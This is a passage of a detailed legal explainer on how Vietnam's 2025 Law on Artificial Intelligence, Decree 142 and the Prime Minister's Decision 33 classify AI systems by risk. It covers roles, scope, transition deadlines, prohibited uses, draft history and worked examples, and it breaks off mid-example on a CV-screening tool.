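# Risk classification of AI systems under Vietnam's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence

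## The law, whom it binds and when its duties begin

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15 (the AI Law), is the country's first standalone statute on AI. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The law firm briefing *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2026) notes that much of the law's design comes from the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act.

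The AI Law bans some uses of AI and regulates the rest according to risk. High-risk systems can cause significant damage to life, health, rights, or public and national interests. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk. Most of the law's duties apply to high-risk systems.

### Roles under Article 3

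The Government's news portal (VGP) carries a full English translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), marked "For reference only". The Vietnamese original is the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), and the differences between the two texts matter in a few places.

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that performs AI functions with varying levels of autonomy. The system uses its inputs to infer outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or digital environment. In the portal's translation, such systems also "have self-adaptation ability after deployment", where a second English version, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has "may exhibit adaptiveness". The Vietnamese phrase literally means "having the capacity to adapt itself",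 which is closer to the portal's wording. On a strict reading, a model whose parameters never change after release might fall outside the definition. Relying on this argument would be risky, because the high-risk list, as law firms summarise it, depends on what a system does and whether a human checks it, and doesn't require the system to keep learning.

The AI Law attaches its duties to roles:

- A developer does some or all of the work of designing, building, training, testing or fine-tuning a model, an algorithm or a system, and also directly controls its parameters, its training data or the technical methods behind it. Both parts of the definition must hold.
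- A provider places a system on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name, brand or trademark. It makes no difference who built the system.
- A deployer uses a system under its control in professional, commercial or service activity. Some English summaries write "implementing party".
- A user interacts directly with a system or uses its outputs.
- An affected person is anyone, including an organisation, whose rights, legitimate interests, life, health, property, reputation or access to services suffer a direct or indirect impact from the system's deployment or outputs.

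Someone who uses a chatbot at home for personal, non-commercial purposes is a user but not a deployer, because the definition of deployer excludes such use. Article 12 still requires users to record serious incidents and give prompt notice of them.

One company can hold several of these roles. Suppose a software company builds a credit-scoring model and sells it under its own brand, and a bank runs it on loan applications. The software company is both developer and provider. The bank is the deployer and also a user, since its staff work with the scores. An applicant who is denied a loan because of a score is an affected person, even if they never used the system.

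If the bank puts the same model into its mobile app under the bank's name, the bank becomes a provider. If its engineers also fine-tune the model on the bank's loan records and control the resulting parameters, the bank is also a developer and holds four roles in a single product. The software company may remain a provider of what it sold, because Article 3 does not limit a product to one provider.

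Article 10 requires the provider to classify a system before use and allows a deployer to rely on the provider's result. A bank that deploys a vendor's system can ask the vendor for its classification, unless the bank rebrands the system, in which case it must classify the system itself.

Viet Law, another law firm, writes in its summary, *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, that the duty to classify applies to the finished system and not to the foundation model (the large general-purpose model) underneath it. It adds that a company that connects another firm's model to its product can change the product's risk level, in which case someone has to classify the product again.

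### Foreign companies and defence uses

Article 2 applies the AI Law to Vietnamese agencies, organisations and individuals, and to foreign organisations and individuals that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. The law therefore covers public bodies, although the portal's translation omits the word "agencies". Under Article 1, AI activities are research, development, provision, deployment and use.

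An October 2025 draft, available as VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao v5.0* (2025), had a wider reach, covering anyone whose activities affected people, organisations or systems in Vietnam. The final text does not contain that wording. The final law almost certainly still binds a company abroad that supplies a system to Vietnamese customers, because providing a system is itself an AI activity and Article 14 requires foreign providers of high-risk systems supplied in Vietnam to have a contact point there. It probably does not cover a company with no Vietnamese customers whose system, running abroad, happens to profile people in Vietnam, though the draft would have.

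The AI Law excludes AI activities that serve only national defence, security or cipher purposes (cipher work is the state's own cryptography). The October draft expressly kept the civilian functions of products with both military and civilian buyers within the law once the products were on the market. The final text has no such rule, but the word "only" probably has the same effect. If a firm sells image-recognition software to the army and to a port operator, the sale to the port operator does not serve only defence.

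"Security" is harder to interpret because Article 3 does not define it, so a police system could be inside or outside the law. According to Viet An Law, Decree 142, which sets out the Government's detailed rules, exempts systems for the internal operations of Party, political, defence and security agencies from publication on the AI portal, the state's single website for classification notices, incident reports and public information on AI systems. This suggests that the law covers some of the systems defence and security agencies run, since they would hardly need the exemption otherwise.

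### The AI Law, Decree 142 and Decision 33

The AI Law is a framework, and two further instruments supply much of the detail. Article 9 sets the three risk tiers and requires the Government to elaborate on them. Article 13 requires the Prime Minister to issue a list of high-risk systems.

The Government issued Decree 142 (No. 142/2026/ND-CP) on 30 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 May. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026), it has 46 articles in eight chapters, on subjects including classification, conformity assessment (confirmation that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements), labelling, incident reports and the AI portal. The Government did not release the final text until 7 May, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). That was six days after the decree's stated effective date, so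 businesses had no time to prepare.

Decision 33 (No. 33/2026/QD-TTg) is the Prime Minister's list of high-risk AI systems, which covers 46 systems in six sectors. Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed it on 30 June 2026, and it took effect on 15 August. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) mistakenly calls it "Decree 33".

The three instruments are most closely linked at the high-risk tier. Article 9 describes that tier by the harm a system can do. Decree 142 ties it to the Prime Minister's list, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) concludes that only listed systems carry the heavier duties. So from 1 March to 15 August 2026, the AI Law had a high-risk tier but no list in force to show which systems belonged in it.

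An older statute, the Law on Digital Technology Industry (No. 71/2025/QH15), also briefly regulated AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's tracker of AI legislation. Its chapter on AI included duties to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated products, as described in VietNamNet's *Vietnam mandates AI generated content labels starting in 2026*. The chapter had been in force for two months when Article 33 of the AI Law repealed it, along with four provisions elsewhere in the older statute.

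The AI Law repeals the older statute's AI provisions. Its Vietnamese text uses *bãi bỏ*, meaning "repeal", and Rajah & Tann Asia told clients in January that the new law would replace those provisions. Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm note from the end of March, contradicts the statute by stating that they continue to apply alongside the new law.

The rest of the Law on Digital Technology Industry remains in force, and parts of it can still affect AI companies. For example, Viet An Law points out that a start-up testing a new product may come under two sandboxes (supervised trials with lighter rules), the general one for digital technology and the separate one for AI in Decree 142. More changes may follow, because the official implementation plan described in VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* requires ministries to review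 existing legislation for overlaps, particularly the Law on Digital Technology Industry.

### When the duties begin

The AI Law applies from 1 March 2026, with no general grace period for systems that went into operation on or after that date.

Article 35 gives more time to providers and deployers of systems already in operation before 1 March 2026. They have 12 months to comply, or 18 if the system is in healthcare, education or finance. The systems may keep running in the meantime. If the state authority responsible for AI finds that a system poses a risk of serious damage, it can require the operator to suspend or end its use.

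Decision 33 has its own transition for listed systems, according to Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) and Tilleke & Gibbins. Listed systems in operation before 15 August 2026 have the same two deadlines as under Article 35. Those that start operating in the six months after that date must comply by 1 March 2027, whatever their sector.

| Start of operation | On the high-risk list? | Deadline in healthcare, education and finance | Deadline in other sectors |
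|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2026 | Yes or no | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| 1 March to 14 August 2026 | Yes | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| 15 August 2026 to mid-February 2027 | Yes | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| After mid-February 2027 | Yes | No transition | No transition |
| On or after 1 March 2026 | No | No transition | No transition |

The last row includes, for example, a medium-risk chatbot launched in May 2026. Its duties applied from the start because it launched too late for Article 35 to cover it and is not on the list, but a listed and more dangerous system launched on the same day has until 2027 to comply.

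Sources disagree on the cut-off date for existing listed systems. Viet Nam News uses the date the list was issued, which would be 30 June 2026. Both law firms use 15 August, when the list took effect, and they are the better guide. The choice of date changes the preparation time for a hospital system launched in July 2026 by six months.

Decision 33 is in some tension with the law it implements. Article 13 of the law requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is put into use, with no exception for new systems, but Decision 33 allows systems launched after 15 August 2026 to meet their obligations months after launch. A provider that uses this extra time is relying on a Prime Minister's decision that is more generous than the law, which ranks above it. Providers can avoid this problem by completing the assessment before launch.

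Labelling duties may start earlier. VCI Legal advises that the decree's rules on marking and labelling AI-made content applied from 1 May 2026 with no grace period, but Article 35 postpones the compliance obligations for older systems without an exception for labels. An operator of an older system could argue for the later date, though 1 May 2026 is the safer one to use. It is also safer to treat the bans in Article 7 as in force since 1 March 2026, because it is hard to read a ban as an obligation that a company may take 12 or 18 months to meet.

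#### Example: an exam-grading system in use since 2025

A university has used an AI system to mark exams and rank students since 2025. Systems that automatically test, evaluate and rank learners are on the government's high-risk list (VGP, *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, 2026).

The system was running before 1 March 2026 and belongs to education, so Article 35 gives it 18 months to comply. Decision 33 also applies because the system was running before 15 August 2026. Both set the deadline at 1 September 2027. The university may keep using the system until then unless the authority intervenes. If it replaced the system with a new one in November 2026, for example, the new one would have to comply by 1 March 2027, six months earlier than the old one.

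#### Example: an airport system launched in October 2026

An airport starts using an AI system in October 2026 to run part of its operations. If the system is on the list, the deadline is 1 March 2027, about five months after launch, because the system started within six months after 15 August 2026. Article 35 does not apply because the system was not running before 1 March 2026, nor does the rule for existing listed systems, which covers only those running before 15 August.

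The airport first needs to check whether its system is on the list. The list includes systems for airport operations, but Rahmat Lim warns that a system must match the specific description and conditions in the list, not just operate in a listed sector. If the airport's system does not match, it has no transition period, and any duties for its lower tier applied from the first day.

### The reported 60-day filing

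Owners of older systems may have had one earlier deadline. According to Viet An Law, Decree 142 required organisations in transition to submit a notice through the AI portal, with a transition plan or compliance scheme, within 60 days of the decree taking effect. The firm gives the deadline as "before June 30, 2026" and says the filing did not require prior approval.

This duty remains unconfirmed. Neither VCI Legal's summary of the decree nor Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) mentions it. The duty would also have been difficult to carry out. On 5 June, with less than four weeks to go, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal had not opened and that the authorities had announced no formal alternative for submissions. The decree has transitional provisions for the period before the portal's launch. A company whose system was running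 before March 2026, and which filed nothing, should check these provisions in the Vietnamese text before assuming either that it missed a deadline or that there was none.

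## Prohibited uses, and how four draft tiers became three

The first check on any AI system is whether Article 7 of the AI Law bans the planned use. The bans apply in every risk tier, so a provider can classify its system correctly and still break them.

In the English text of the National Assembly of Vietnam, Article 7 prohibits:

- exploiting or taking over an AI system to break the law or infringe other people's rights
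- developing, providing, deploying or using a system for acts that the law already prohibits
- doing so to deceive or manipulate people, purposefully and systematically, by simulating real persons or events, causing serious harm
- doing so to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups and cause harm to them or others
- doing so to create or spread fake content that could seriously endanger national security, social order or safety
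- collecting or using data for AI in breach of the laws on data, personal data, intellectual property or cybersecurity
- obstructing, disabling or falsifying the human control that the AI Law requires
- concealing information that the law requires people to disclose, or removing or falsifying mandatory labels and warnings
- abusing research, testing or evaluation of AI systems to break the law.

These bans also bind private individuals, such as someone who clones a neighbour's voice at home to run a scam.

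Several of the bans rely on other rules to define what is prohibited. The ban on using AI for illegal acts changes little for a fraudster, who is already breaking the law, but it also covers the developer who builds a tool for the fraud. A company that trains a model on unlawfully collected personal data breaks the AI Law as well as the data protection rules.

The ban on disabling human control matters most for high-risk systems, because Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can supervise and intervene. A hospital technician who switches off human control of a high-risk system breaches Article 7 even if no patient is harmed. The ban on concealment covers someone who strips the label from an AI-made video of a real person, since Article 11 requires that label. It does not require a provider to publish its source code, which Article 14 expressly protects.

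### How the qualifiers narrow the bans

The deception ban is the narrowest. The use must simulate real people or events, the deception must be both purposeful and systematic, and there must be serious harm to people's rights or legitimate interests. The ban on exploiting vulnerable groups requires harm, but the harm need not be serious. The ban on fake content requires only a capacity to cause serious danger, but the danger must be to national security, social order or safety.

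It is unclear whether the ban on deception applies only after serious harm has occurred. The words "causing serious harm" suggest that it does. But they appear in a list of purposes for which nobody may develop or use AI, so an authority could argue that aiming to cause such harm is enough. Providers would be safer planning for this stricter reading.

The AI Law does not define "serious harm" or "systematic". Unlike Articles 8 to 14, Article 7 does not require the Government to supply further detail.

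#### Example: a cloned doctor in an advertisement

A company that sells food supplements uses AI to make a video in which a well-known doctor appears to recommend its product. The doctor never agreed to this. The company shows the video to 200,000 people without labelling it as AI-generated, and several thousand of them buy a bottle for the equivalent of $10.

The video simulates a real person, and the company wants viewers to believe it. A paid campaign on this scale is probably systematic, though a single post might not be. Serious harm is harder to show because each buyer has lost very little. The damage to the doctor's reputation might be serious enough, because the ban also protects people who were not deceived.

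The company should not rely on this doubt. If another law forbids the advertisement, for example as false advertising, the ban on illegal acts applies even if the harm is small. Article 11 also requires a label on the video, and leaving it off probably counts as concealing required information. If the company aimed the video at elderly people with dementia and persuaded them to stop taking their medicine, the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups would very likely apply too.

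### The banned tier in the drafts

The final law has no "unacceptable" risk tier, and descriptions of a four-tier system are accurate only for the drafts. MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025) reported the day after the vote that the tiers had been cut from four to three, with separate provisions on prohibited conduct.

The Ministry of Science and Technology invited public comments on a draft until 20 October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025). Two versions from that month, both written for adoption by the National Assembly, show how quickly the text was changing.

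Version 2.0, dated 6 October, defined the top tier, unacceptable risk, broadly. It covered systems whose design, development or use could have a serious effect on national security, social order and safety, ethics, culture or human rights, if that effect could not be remedied or reduced. It also covered systems that carried out, supported or facilitated illegal acts. Version 5.0, dated 10 October, dropped ethics and culture. It covered systems that could cause serious and irreparable damage to human rights, national security, or social order and safety, as well as systems used for illegal acts.

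Versions 2.0 and 5.0 gave the same six examples of banned systems, including social scoring and large face-recognition databases, but Version 2.0 banned them only for commercial purposes or where they had a large-scale impact. It also exempted research in a controlled environment away from the public and let the Prime Minister add systems to a list of banned ones. Version 5.0 banned the systems "in any form" and removed the Prime Minister's list and the research exemption, although its Article 1 still left research systems outside the law.

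Under the October timetable, the law would have taken effect on 1 January 2026 and the bans 12 months later. The final law does not delay the bans, so they take effect ten months earlier than under that timetable.

The bill still had four tiers when science minister Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng presented it to the National Assembly on 21 November. VietNamNet describes the bill's top tier through examples and gives no general definition. The bill banned developing, distributing, deploying or using systems in that tier in any form.

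| Use | October drafts | Bill of 21 November, per VietNamNet | AI Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts already illegal | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Manipulation | Banned if deliberate, if it removed people's autonomy and led to physical or mental harm | Banned if it caused serious harm; deceptive deepfakes also banned | Banned if it simulates real people or events and meets the other conditions |
| Exploiting vulnerable groups | Banned | Banned | Banned |
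| Dangerous fake content | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Social scoring that led to unfair treatment in unrelated settings | Banned | Not mentioned | Not banned by name |
| Large face databases built by unlawful, untargeted collection | Banned | Not mentioned | Covered by the ban on unlawful data use |
| Opposing the State | Banned | Not mentioned | Banned only where another law forbids the act |
| Other systems on a Prime Minister's list | Banned in version 2.0 only | Not mentioned | No such list |

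### What survived, moved or disappeared

If VietNamNet's list is complete, most of the narrowing took place before 21 November, while the top tier still existed, because the bill's banned uses are close to those in Article 7. An English translation of the draft that the National Assembly voted on already has three tiers and nearly the final wording of Article 7. A list of prohibited acts therefore replaced the top tier in the 19 days between the bill's presentation on 21 November and the vote on 10 December.

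Social scoring is the clearest example of a ban dropped from the drafts. The October drafts would probably have banned a landlords' association from scoring tenants on their social media posts and refusing flats to those with low scores. Under the AI Law, this is lawful unless it breaks another rule, such as one on personal data, and the system is high-risk only if it is on the Prime Minister's list.

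The manipulation ban also became narrower. The deception ban in Article 7 requires the simulation of a real person or event, which the October drafts did not. The drafts could have covered a companion chatbot designed to make lonely adults dependent on it, if this took away their autonomy and damaged their mental health. This chatbot imitates nobody, so the deception ban would not apply. The ban on exploiting vulnerable groups might, but only if these users count as vulnerable.

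In the October drafts, that ban referred to age, disability and economic or social circumstances. Article 7 instead names children, the elderly, people with disabilities, ethnic minorities and people whose legal capacity or understanding is limited. Economic circumstances are no longer listed, although the word "including" leaves room to argue that poor borrowers, for example, are a vulnerable group.

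One part of the old top tier, national security, moved down to the high-risk tier. Version 5.0 defined high risk by damage to life, health, rights and important public interests. The AI Law's definition includes damage to national interests and national security. The other two tiers hardly changed, except that the medium tier lost an exception for cases where the use of AI was obvious from the context.

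### Why the tier disappeared

Neither the Government nor the National Assembly appears to have explained why the tier was dropped. *NA passes first ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the state news agency VNA, comes closest to giving a reason. It says the law avoids "rigid risk classifications" and lets the Prime Minister update the high-risk list without an amendment. This explains why the high-risk list is outside the statute but not why the top tier was removed, since Version 2.0 had a top tier and still let the Prime Minister update the list of banned systems.

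The Government of Vietnam's *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), its formal submission of the bill, is dated 7 November, so it is unlikely to explain a change that came after the minister had presented four tiers. The National Assembly's Committee for Science, Technology and Environment also reviewed the bill. VietNamNet reports the committee's comments on data quality, cybersecurity and the accountability of foreign providers, but no objection to the number of tiers.

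A ban on conduct may have replaced the top tier for a practical reason. By November that tier consisted mostly of purposes, and a provider has to classify a system before it knows what every customer will do with it. Banning conduct avoids that problem, though this explanation is only an inference from the texts.

### What changes when a ban is not a tier

Article 7 prohibits certain things people do with AI systems, whereas the risk tiers classify the systems themselves. A fraudster who uses a voice-cloning tool to impersonate a bank's customers breaks Article 7, but the tool does not move into a "banned" class. A film studio can still use it to dub an actor with the actor's consent.

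Article 7 bans providing a system for a prohibited purpose. This wording helps providers of general-purpose tools, because misuse by one customer does not show that the provider had that purpose. A provider that markets its image generator as a way to forge identity documents would find it much harder to deny having a prohibited purpose.

The change also drops a power proposed in the October drafts, to ban a system for the damage it could cause even if nobody intended any. Under the AI Law, a system with a lawful purpose is high-risk at most, however dangerous it is. The authorities can still suspend particular systems, but Article 7 does not let them ban a type of system for its capabilities alone.

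### Who classifies and who answers doubtful cases

The October drafts would have required the provider or importer to classify a system before its release. Version 2.0 defined an importer as a person or organisation based in Vietnam that brings in a system under a foreign name or brand. Version 5.0 kept the importer's duty but dropped the definition. The November bill, as VietNamNet describes it, placed the duty on providers. The AI Law does the same, so a Vietnamese reseller of a foreign-branded system does not have to classify it.

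Neither October draft required deployers to make the first classification. Version 2.0 required the provider or deployer to reclassify a system after a significant change in its risk and to report this within five working days. If the risk had risen, a system that needed assessment before sale had to stop running at once. Under Article 10 of the AI Law, a deployer whose changes create new or higher risks must work with the provider to reclassify the system, but the article sets no deadline.

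Under both October drafts, providers would take doubtful cases to the Ministry of Science and Technology, the standing agency of a new National AI Committee to be chaired by the Prime Minister. The committee was dropped, according to VNA, but providers still take their questions to the ministry.

The legal status of the answer has changed more than the office that gives it. Under version 5.0, a provider could ask for written confirmation of its system's tier, and the confirmation had legal force. The draft also gave providers a right to complain or sue over the authority's decisions. Article 10 of the AI Law only lets a provider ask for guidance, and it does not make the answer binding. The guidance does not cover whether a use is banned, because a ban is no longer a risk level. A company unsure whether Article 7 bans its system will probably need legal advice, and may want to ask the ministry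 anyway.

### Penalties in the drafts

The October drafts set no amounts for fines and referred to the general laws on administrative and criminal penalties. VietNamNet reports that the November bill set a maximum administrative fine of 2 billion dong (about $82,000) for organisations and 1 billion dong for individuals. In severe cases, fines could reach 2% of an organisation's revenue in the previous year, and repeat offenders could face up to 2% of global revenue.

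VietNamNet does not explain how the percentages related to the fixed maximum. Presumably they replaced it in the worst cases, since 2% of revenue exceeds 2 billion dong for any company with revenue above 100 billion dong. A company with revenue of 1 trillion dong could have been fined 20 billion dong.

The final law dropped the revenue-based fines and relies on the civil code for compensation, according to MLex. Version 5.0 required providers and deployers of high-risk systems to have liability insurance or equivalent financial security, but Article 14 of the final law only encourages them to take out insurance or make similar arrangements.

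## Assigning a system to high, medium or low risk

If Article 7 does not ban the planned use, the provider assigns the system to a risk tier before putting it into use. Article 6 of Decree 142, which Nam Dương, in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, sets out in full, makes the provider legally responsible for the accuracy and truthfulness of the result. The tests come in this order:

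1. If the system matches an entry on the Prime Minister's list in Decision 33, including the entry's conditions, it is high-risk.
2. If not, and the system could confuse, influence or manipulate users who do not realise that they face AI or AI-made content, it is medium-risk, unless an exclusion applies.
3. Any other system is low-risk.

Risk tiers apply to finished systems, not to the models inside them, so the same language model can be used in both a low-risk translation tool and a high-risk exam-grading system.

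The Ministry of Science and Technology provides an electronic tool to help with classification. Using it is optional and does not start an approval procedure, according to VietQ's *Thiết lập cổng dữ liệu quốc gia, phát triển hệ sinh thái* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of the decree.

### Whether the damage or the list decides

Article 9 of the AI Law defines high risk by the damage a system could cause. It also sets criteria for every tier: the impact on human rights, safety and security; the sector; and the number of users and scale of the effects. On its own, the article would leave each provider to judge how much harm its system might cause. Article 6 of Decree 142 instead requires a check of whether the system is on the list of high-risk systems. Software that reads hospital scans could cause significant damage to health by missing tumours, but it is not on the list, so it is not high-risk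 under the decree.

The AI Law ranks above the decree, so a court could in principle hold that Article 9 covers a dangerous system missing from the list. This is unlikely to affect many providers, because Article 9 requires the Government to supply the detail, Article 13 provides for a single list of high-risk systems, and it would be hard to fault a provider for following the decree.

Article 8 of the decree complicates matters by adding its own criteria for high risk. In Viet An Law's summary, these include:

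- the possible damage, the degree of automation, how far the system supports final decisions, and how well people can supervise it and intervene
- use in an essential sector or one directly related to public interests
- the number of people affected, or the system's connection to critical infrastructure.

The wording of Article 6 makes the list the only test for high risk. The article refers providers to Article 9 of the decree for the medium tier but does not mention Article 8. The criteria in Article 8 therefore guide the officials who draw up the list, and a provider cannot use them to classify its own system as high-risk. The firm writes that a system is high-risk when it meets one or more of these criteria, but if providers had to apply that test themselves, almost any system in an essential sector would be high-risk.

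The effect of the exclusions in Article 8 is less clear. Under Article 2 of Decision 33, systems count as high-risk if they may cause significant damage and Article 8(2) of the decree does not exclude them. The reference to Article 8(2) may only explain how the drafters chose the entries on the list. But it appears in the main text of the decision and refers to systems, so a provider could argue that an excluded system is not high-risk even if it matches an entry. Article 6 of the decree, which ranks above the decision, has no such exception. A provider would be safer asking the ministry before relying on an exclusion to escape the list.

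### The 46 systems on the list

LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the list in English. Each entry has a name and a description, which usually begins "Applicable only where". The third column below counts the entries that apply only if no person approves, checks or supervises what the system does. A few entries are borderline, so the count is approximate.

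| Sector | Entries | Only without human approval, checks or supervision | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 26 | Self-driving vehicles, traffic signals, air traffic control, baggage screening |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | 3 | Deciding applications under ethnic policies, stopping benefits on suspicion of fraud |
| Education | 3 | 0 | Grading exams, monitoring learners' behaviour |
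| Health | 2 | 1 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | 2 | Automatic payments, automatic loan decisions |
| Court proceedings | 1 | 0 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

About 32 of the 46 entries therefore depend on the absence of a human. For example, a system that analyses maintenance data and clears an aircraft to fly is high-risk only if no licensed engineer reviews its decision.

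Some other entries apply regardless of human involvement. An exam-grading system is on the list if its results officially determine grades or rankings in the national education system, whether or not a teacher approves them. A system that scores applications for benefits under ethnic policies can be high-risk even though a state authority makes the decision. A system that infers people's religion or ethnicity can also be high-risk if officials use the results for inspections or other administrative measures.

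Some conditions are very specific. The entry on allocating take-off and landing slots covers only international airports with more than five million passengers a year. The autopilot entry excludes conventional autopilots certified before the Law on Civil Aviation took effect.

A provider can often avoid the high-risk tier by adding a person who approves the system's outputs. That may be the intention, since it gives people more control over important decisions. It also gives providers an incentive to add token approval, for example by having a supervisor confirm hundreds of recommendations an hour without looking at them. Tilleke & Gibbins describe many of the entries as applying where there is no "meaningful human review", but the entries themselves don't use the word "meaningful". Several require "independent" approval or verification, which gives the authorities some grounds to object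 to approval without real review, though others require only "confirmation".

### Certainty and gaps

The main argument for a closed list is certainty. A provider is responsible for classifying its system accurately, and it would be harsh to hold it responsible for a wrong guess about future harm. With a list, two companies selling the same product should give it the same classification.

But some entries on the list are less certain. Part of the entry on monitoring learners covers frequent automatic feedback that causes psychological distress or infringes privacy, but a provider has to classify the system before any learner has used it. The entry on self-study content requires "large scale" deployment but gives no number. The entry on automated driving also covers AI decisions that directly determine a vehicle's control actions and may affect safety. Taken literally, this could include automatic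 emergency braking in an ordinary car, although the entry's title refers to "high-level automated driving".

The list's gaps are a more serious weakness. Twenty-five of the 46 entries concern aviation, including one for assigning aircraft to gates. The health entries cover robots that operate on or treat patients, but not software for diagnosing diseases such as cancer, for triage or for prescribing. The list has no entry for recruitment or insurance, and none for welfare benefits outside ethnic policy. It covers systems that use cameras to detect violations automatically at transport hubs and major public infrastructure, but has no general entry for policing.

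Some rules still apply to systems that are not on the list. Under Article 12 of the AI Law, the authorities can suspend or recall any system when necessary to deal with an incident, and Article 6 lets ministries set safety requirements for their own sectors. These powers only partly make up for a system's absence from the list, because the first usually applies after something has gone wrong and the second depends on each ministry setting requirements.

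### The State Bank's thresholds

The two banking entries are incomplete without amounts set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank. In August 2026 it proposed sorting banks' AI systems into three risk levels, according to Dân trí's *Ứng dụng AI trong ngân hàng sẽ được phân theo 3 mức* (2026). The proposal probably led to its Circular 53/2026, on safety, risk management and the conditions for using AI in banking. Thanh Xuân's *AI tự động thanh toán trên 10 triệu đồng/giao dịch* (2026) reported on 8 October that the bank had just issued the circular. It took effect on 15 November, three months after the list. It is unclear whether the circular kept all three proposed levels, but it sets thresholds for high risk.

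An automatic transfer system for individual customers is high-risk if it makes transfers above 10 million dong (about $400) each, or above 20 million dong in total per day, according to Dân trí's *AI tự động chuyển tiền trên 10 triệu đồng* (2026). *Từ 15/11, chuyển tiền trên 10 triệu đồng, 50 triệu đồng* (Đức Huy, 2026) gives the threshold for organisations as 50 million dong per payment. News reports differ on whether a transfer of exactly 10 million dong counts as high-risk. Ánh Hồng's headline, *Giao dịch cá nhân từ 10 triệu đồng/lần do AI thực hiện* (2026), uses "from" 10 million where the others use "above", so a bank that sets its limit at that figure should check the circular itself.

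Thanh Xuân explains that one qualifying type of transaction is enough to make a system high-risk. Suppose a bank's AI assistant automatically pays three bills of 7 million dong each for a customer on the same day. Each payment is below the limit, but the total of 21 million dong makes the whole assistant high-risk. The bank could avoid this by capping payments or having a person approve them first. Decision 33 refers only to "human" review, approval or oversight, so the customer's own confirmation might be enough, but the bank would need to ask to be sure.

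#### Example: loans without an officer's approval

A lender uses an AI system that scores applicants, approves or rejects their applications and pays out approved loans within minutes, without involving a credit officer.

The system makes the final decision and the lender acts on it directly, so the system is high-risk if the loans reach the threshold set in the State Bank's circular. VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026) confirms that the circular puts AI credit decisions above a threshold in the high-risk group and requires banks to monitor such systems continuously. If all the lender's loans are below the threshold, the system is not high-risk.

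The circular also requires banks to explain automated decisions and let a person review them if a customer complains, according to Dân trí's *Giao dịch ngân hàng tự động bằng AI* (2026). The system stays on the list despite such a review, because the review happens after the decision and the entry applies when no officer independently approves the loan before the lender grants it.

It is less clear whether the list covers a system that rejects weak applications by itself but sends the others to an officer. The entry covers final decisions "approving or rejecting" credit, but it also requires the lender to use the decision directly to grant credit or pay out a loan. A system that can only reject applications does neither, so it may fall outside the list, even though no officer reviews the applications it rejects.

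#### Example: the same system with an officer's approval

The lender now has a credit officer approve every loan. The officer sees the score and the application, and can disagree with the system.

The system is no longer high-risk, whatever the size of the loans. It is probably not medium-risk either, because applicants deal with the officer and the score stays inside the company. That leaves it low-risk, so no dossier or notice is required. However, the officer's approval must be independent. If the lender expects officers to accept every recommendation, the authorities could disregard the approval and treat the system as high-risk.

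### The medium-risk test and its exclusions

The medium tier depends on whether a system could mislead people, regardless of how much damage this could cause. A voice assistant that sounds human may be medium-risk even if it only takes restaurant bookings.

Article 9 of the decree excludes some systems that might otherwise meet the test. According to Viet An Law, these include technical editing tools that neither create new content nor change the identity of the subject, and systems that do not interact with the public or supply it with services or content, directly or through a third party or online platform. Tilleke & Gibbins lists internal systems, office-support tools, some back-end processing, and AI in games, films, art and other creative work, but does not separate the exclusions for medium risk from those for high risk.

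A company that uses AI to draft internal memos can treat the tool as low-risk because non-public systems are excluded from the medium tier. That exclusion no longer applies if the company uses the same tool to write product reviews and pays an agency to post them. The labelling duties in Article 11 of the AI Law apply in every tier, so they still cover systems excluded from the medium tier. For example, a film with an AI-made double of a real actor needs a label, though the label may take a form that does not spoil the film.

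#### Example: a customer chatbot that discloses it is AI

An online shop's chatbot answers questions about deliveries. Every conversation opens with a notice that the customer is talking to an AI system.

The chatbot may be medium-risk, although the wording of the test suggests that it is low-risk because customers can recognise that it is AI. Article 11 already requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI. If disclosure were enough to leave the medium tier, almost every chatbot that followed the law would be low-risk. The final law also dropped the drafts' exception for obvious uses of AI.

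The law's wording probably still makes the shop's chatbot low-risk, provided that customers cannot miss the notice. Classifying it as medium-risk requires the provider to prepare a dossier and notify the ministry, but wrongly classifying it as low-risk could lead to an order to reclassify it or suspend its use. For a chatbot with many customers, medium risk is the safer choice until the ministry gives a clear answer.

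#### Example: a CV-screening tool

An employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants and reject the bottom half before anyone reads their CVs. The tool could harm people's legitimate interests on a large scale, particularly if it systematically marks down women or older applicants.

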